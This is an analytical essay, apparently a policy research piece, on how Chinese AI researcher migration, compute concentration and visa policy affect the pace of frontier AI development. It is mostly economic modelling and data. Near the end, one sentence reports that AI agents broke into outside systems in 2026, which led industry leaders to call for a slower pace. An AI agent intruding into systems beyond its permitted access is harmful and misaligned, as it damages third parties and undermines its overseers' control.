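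New researchers help most where compute is scarce if they can easily substitute for it, and where compute is plentiful if they can't. In the second case, moving researchers to a laboratory with less compute slows research overall. Suppose two developers have 100 researchers each, but one has four times the standard compute and the other has a quarter of it. Moving 20 researchers from the first to the second reduces combined research effort by 3 percent when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2 and by 13 percent when it is 0.5.

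In Whitfill and Wu's full model, the pace of progress depends on research effort, F, raised to a power of at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a power of 0.5, for example, 46 percent more effort would speed up progress by only 21 percent. The model also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve.

### What developers' spending suggests

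Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more chips per employee, while one that can't should hardly change the ratio.

The companies did buy far more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But their models also grew, and testing an idea on a larger model takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its own, and got a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing unless the company also ran more experiments.

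| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations (one company in one year) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But the estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below 1, so pricing compute differently is enough to change the result from easy substitutes to weak complements.

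The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite that estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and call the findings on σ inconclusive.

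Even a precise σ would describe the average employee, because the staff numbers include people in operations and sales and the model treats everyone's work as identical. The model therefore cannot estimate the value of an exceptional researcher.

The effect of a small change in an input can be estimated without knowing σ. If a company always buys whichever input adds most per dollar, losing 1 percent of an input lowers research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models.

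If all 600 people came from the United States, where they would be 17 percent of the authors working in the country, it would lose about 6 percent of its research effort by this rule. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations that research effort triples each year. At that rate, 6 percent is about three weeks' growth. Losing only the 141 people in the proportional case would delay the United States by less than a week.

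The rule is unreliable for a change as large as 17 percent. For the compute-rich developer in the example above, with σ at 0.5, losing 17 percent of researchers would cut research effort by 14 percent, or about seven weeks' growth. These delays are also calculated as if all NeurIPS authors worked for frontier developers, though many are doctoral students. A few weeks is still a useful estimate of the effect, and it is much smaller than most political arguments about researchers from China imply.

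### Research that AI systems now do

AI systems already do part of the work of AI researchers. Staff at Anthropic told the company in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

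Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating with no more people or chips only if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index. A fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points since early 2025 equals about 9 percent per point, so developers still depended on additional people and chips, though the gain per point has been rising.

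Partial automation can make a good researcher more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of required tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of these human tasks and 50 hours of coding. A researcher who does the human tasks in 10 percent less time saves five hours out of 100. If AI reduces the coding to almost nothing, the same researcher saves five hours out of about 50, twice the proportion.

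The model also assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. If each project needs only two hours of human work, a small team can run so many projects that it runs out of chips before it runs out of staff time, and one more researcher adds little. A recruitment policy that starts with doctoral students takes five years or more to produce experienced researchers. By then, the period when human experts are most valuable could be over, although nobody knows how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated.

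Automating AI research makes compute more valuable, because chips can then run AI systems that do research as well as the experiments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The speedup is only roughly the square root of the compute advantage because many of the extra experiments and AI workers would duplicate others' efforts.

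### Compute by country

China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that its frontier developers are six to nine months behind. If the two countries' rivalry over AI models were "essentially a proxy competition for talent", as the Carnegie Endowment's Ma and Yang describe it, China should be ahead, or at least level. Wang puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at about nine times.

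Epoch AI's estimates are similar. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips. That leaves 12 to 18 percent of capacity for all other countries.

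The concentration index for compute is at least 0.53, compared with 0.29 for researchers. Even if the number of researchers from China in third countries doubled, the United States would still have several times as much compute as all other countries combined.

Dividing each country's share of compute by its share of NeurIPS authors shows where researchers are likely to wait for chips. The United States has eight or nine times as much compute per author as China, and three to five times as much as other countries. The ratios are approximate because much of this compute serves customers rather than researchers. But if research needs people and chips in fairly fixed proportions, a researcher who moves from California to Singapore or Paris will usually get less done.

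Only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 were in China, according to Epoch AI data reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). One of the largest in China is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the cooling units and work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales.

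Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger runs chips equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI processors, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the highest. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

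China cannot quickly make up the difference in compute with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. They attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to American export controls, which limit its chip manufacturing.

Money is also scarcer in China. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Other countries would find it even harder to pay for compute on this scale. Canada plans to spend C$1.7 billion over 12 years on recruiting researchers, which is about 1.5 percent of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025.

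The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with a fixed amount of compute would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the world total in a year, however many researchers it hired.

### Concentration among companies

Many companies share a country's compute, so AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount one project can use matters, not the national total. In its slightly older estimates, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China could narrow the gap by combining its chips in one national project, even if its share of world compute stayed the same. That would make development inside China more concentrated and its competition with the United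 States closer.

Researchers can also spread out geographically without weakening the largest companies. A researcher who moves from Google's offices in California to its laboratory in Zurich, for example, still works for Google.

New companies have a larger effect. If five frontier developers have equal shares of the field, the concentration index is 0.20. If some of their researchers found a sixth, the index falls to 0.17 if the new company grows as large as the others, or to 0.18 if it captures only 5 percent of the field. Both outcomes depend much more on whether investors pay for compute than on how many researchers leave.

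Successful founders can also sell to a larger company. Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs, which the chip company AMD has bought for $8.2 billion, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国*. A government can keep a company independent by blocking such a sale, as China did when it stopped Meta from buying Manus, but this may also discourage the next founder from starting a company in the same country.

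### How much a few people could matter

Average effects can hide the importance of exceptional people. If Apple had hired Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI might not exist and China might have one fewer frontier developer, an effect that no plausible number of departures by ordinary researchers would have had.

However, Yang's value to China depends on what would have happened without him. Moonshot's investors would probably have funded another Chinese company, and many of Moonshot's engineers would have worked there. If that company had done nearly as well, Yang's choice mattered much less to China than it did to Moonshot.

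The same reasoning applies to the researchers from China at OpenAI and at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where they reportedly made up half of the first members. Without them, both companies would have hired the next people on their lists. If Meta's first choice would have advanced a project by ten weeks and its second choice by nine, hiring the second instead would delay the project by one week.

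The gap between a company's first and second choice of hire could be much wider for rare skills, such as rescuing a very large training run that has started to fail. Few people have had the chance to learn this, because few companies train models that large. The pay companies offer suggests they believe the gap is wide, though they may also be paying to keep someone away from a competitor.

Other evidence about the makeup of these teams is weaker. When OpenAI presented its image generator Images 2.0 in April 2026, social media users said that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese. They were guessing from appearance, which doesn't show whether someone came from China or was born in the United States.

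### Unwritten know-how

Researchers who move also take unwritten knowledge with them, which worries supporters of tighter research security. A newcomer who warns a team about an approach that failed elsewhere can save it a great deal of compute. Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution say that most of the 80 DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation are now in China and brought home methods from American research.

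The value of this knowledge can be roughly expressed in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a lead of six to nine months in algorithms would be equivalent to having 1.7 to 2.3 times as much compute. Even if returnees carried the whole American lead in algorithms to China, which no small group could, the gain would be well below the sevenfold or ninefold difference in chips.

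If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, that lead would be equivalent to having 3.2 to 5.6 times as much compute, and secrets would be worth nearly as much as chips. But secrets would also go out of date faster, so a developer would need a steady supply of new arrivals, not just one group of returnees.

Some know-how loses much of its value when a researcher moves somewhere with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. A researcher who perfected such a method at Google could find that no computer at a university in Toronto or Lausanne is large enough for it to help.

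Knowledge also crosses borders without anyone moving. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that most Chinese developers publish their code and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. Luong argues that this openness helps China stay close to the frontier with little compute. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic, a frontier developer, wants the US government to disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and tighten controls on chips. It would benefit commercially from both, but its priorities suggest that it worries more about distillation and China's access to chips than about departing staff.

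Published weights do not show how the developer prepared the data or what went wrong in training, so they do not fully replace an experienced colleague. But any one person's move can add less as developers publish or copy more.

### Whether recruitment slows China's developers

Some supporters of easier American visas argue that every researcher from China who settles in the United States weakens Chinese competitors. If all 600 people in the earlier scenario came from China, China would lose 14 percent of its authors. For a developer with a quarter of the standard compute, that loss would cut research effort by 10 percent if σ is 2, but only by 3 percent if σ is 0.5.

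China could also quickly replace the researchers it lost. If its number of NeurIPS authors kept growing at the 2022 to 2025 rate, new researchers would make up for the loss in about five months, although they would have less experience. Most of the people another country could recruit are students who have not yet worked on a frontier model, while leading staff at Chinese companies now reportedly need permission even to travel.

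The claim is more convincing for a few dozen senior people than for researchers in general. To test it, someone could list the lead researchers on each major Chinese model since 2023 and record when any of them left for a foreign employer or another Chinese one. If teams that lost a lead researcher then released models later, or released weaker ones, than similar teams that kept theirs, individual departures matter. Departures to Chinese competitors are more common and so would provide more cases, but they show only the loss to the company, not to the country.

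### Whether recruitment speeds up American developers

The argument that researchers from China help American developers is stronger, because those developers have the most compute. In the example, 17 percent more researchers would raise the compute-rich developer's research effort by 6 percent if σ is 2 and by 13 percent if σ is 0.5. Damien Ma wants the United States to withdraw the 2020 proclamation that keeps out some Chinese graduate students, because its rapid progress in AI depends heavily on researchers from China.

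Withdrawing the proclamation would mainly bring in students, so developers would benefit only after several years. It would not help experienced researchers who are waiting for a work visa. American companies can also hire people from elsewhere or open an office abroad, so they gain less from any one visa than the full value of the researcher who receives it.

The H-1B visa lottery offers a good test because chance largely decided which applicants got a visa until the government began to favour higher wages. Researchers could compare AI teams whose chosen candidates won with teams whose candidates lost, looking at what each team published or released over the next three years. They would need government records and the developers' cooperation, since outsiders can't see who applied for which job.

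Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to measure the role of compute. Developers could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most managers said that more researchers would hardly help without more compute, σ is probably low. A developer could also randomly assign teams different amounts of compute and staff time, which would be more reliable but far more expensive.

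Faster development is not necessarily a benefit. Parrack notes that the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems. He argues that the United States can slow down and keep its main advantage over China, which is compute rather than its lead of a few months. On that view, recruitment would help most if new staff worked on security and safety, and a policy that only made models improve faster could add to the risk.

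### Whether third countries could spread capability or safety expertise

Capability would spread to third countries if researchers joined companies there that train their own models, such as Mistral in Paris. But Mistral's models are behind the frontier, and third countries together have at most 18 percent of the world's recently added compute. More researchers could probably help these countries build good specialised models and adapt open ones with their current resources, but training several new frontier models would require much more money and many more chips.

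Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated, even a small technical lead could give one company or government far more power than the others. Spreading skilled people more widely offers some protection against that, but a larger number of capable developers would find it harder to agree to slow down. People who worry about concentrated power and people who worry about losing control of AI may therefore want different things from the same policy.

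Safety research may be easier to spread because part of it needs less compute. A team in Singapore or Zurich can download an open Chinese model close to the frontier, study how it works internally and test how easily someone could misuse it. The team would have less freedom to study the most advanced American models, because their developers keep the weights secret and decide which outsiders get access.

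Moving researchers to third countries could also help diplomacy. Researchers from China who work in these countries often have former classmates in both Beijing and California, and could help China and the United States exchange safety findings. Anthropic wants a large American lead but says it supports engagement with AI experts in China on safety. However, someone whom neither government trusts would be a poor go-between, and security screening in several third countries could keep out the people with the closest contacts in China.

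The migration studies cannot test any of this because they do not separate safety researchers from other authors. Separating them would be fairly easy. The Carnegie Endowment could sort its 5,823 papers by topic, record how much compute each one used, and list each safety author's first degree and workplace. Repeating this every few years would show whether researchers from China who move to third countries keep working on safety. It would be harder to learn whether frontier developers use these researchers' findings, because the developers would have to say which outside results changed how they train or release a model.
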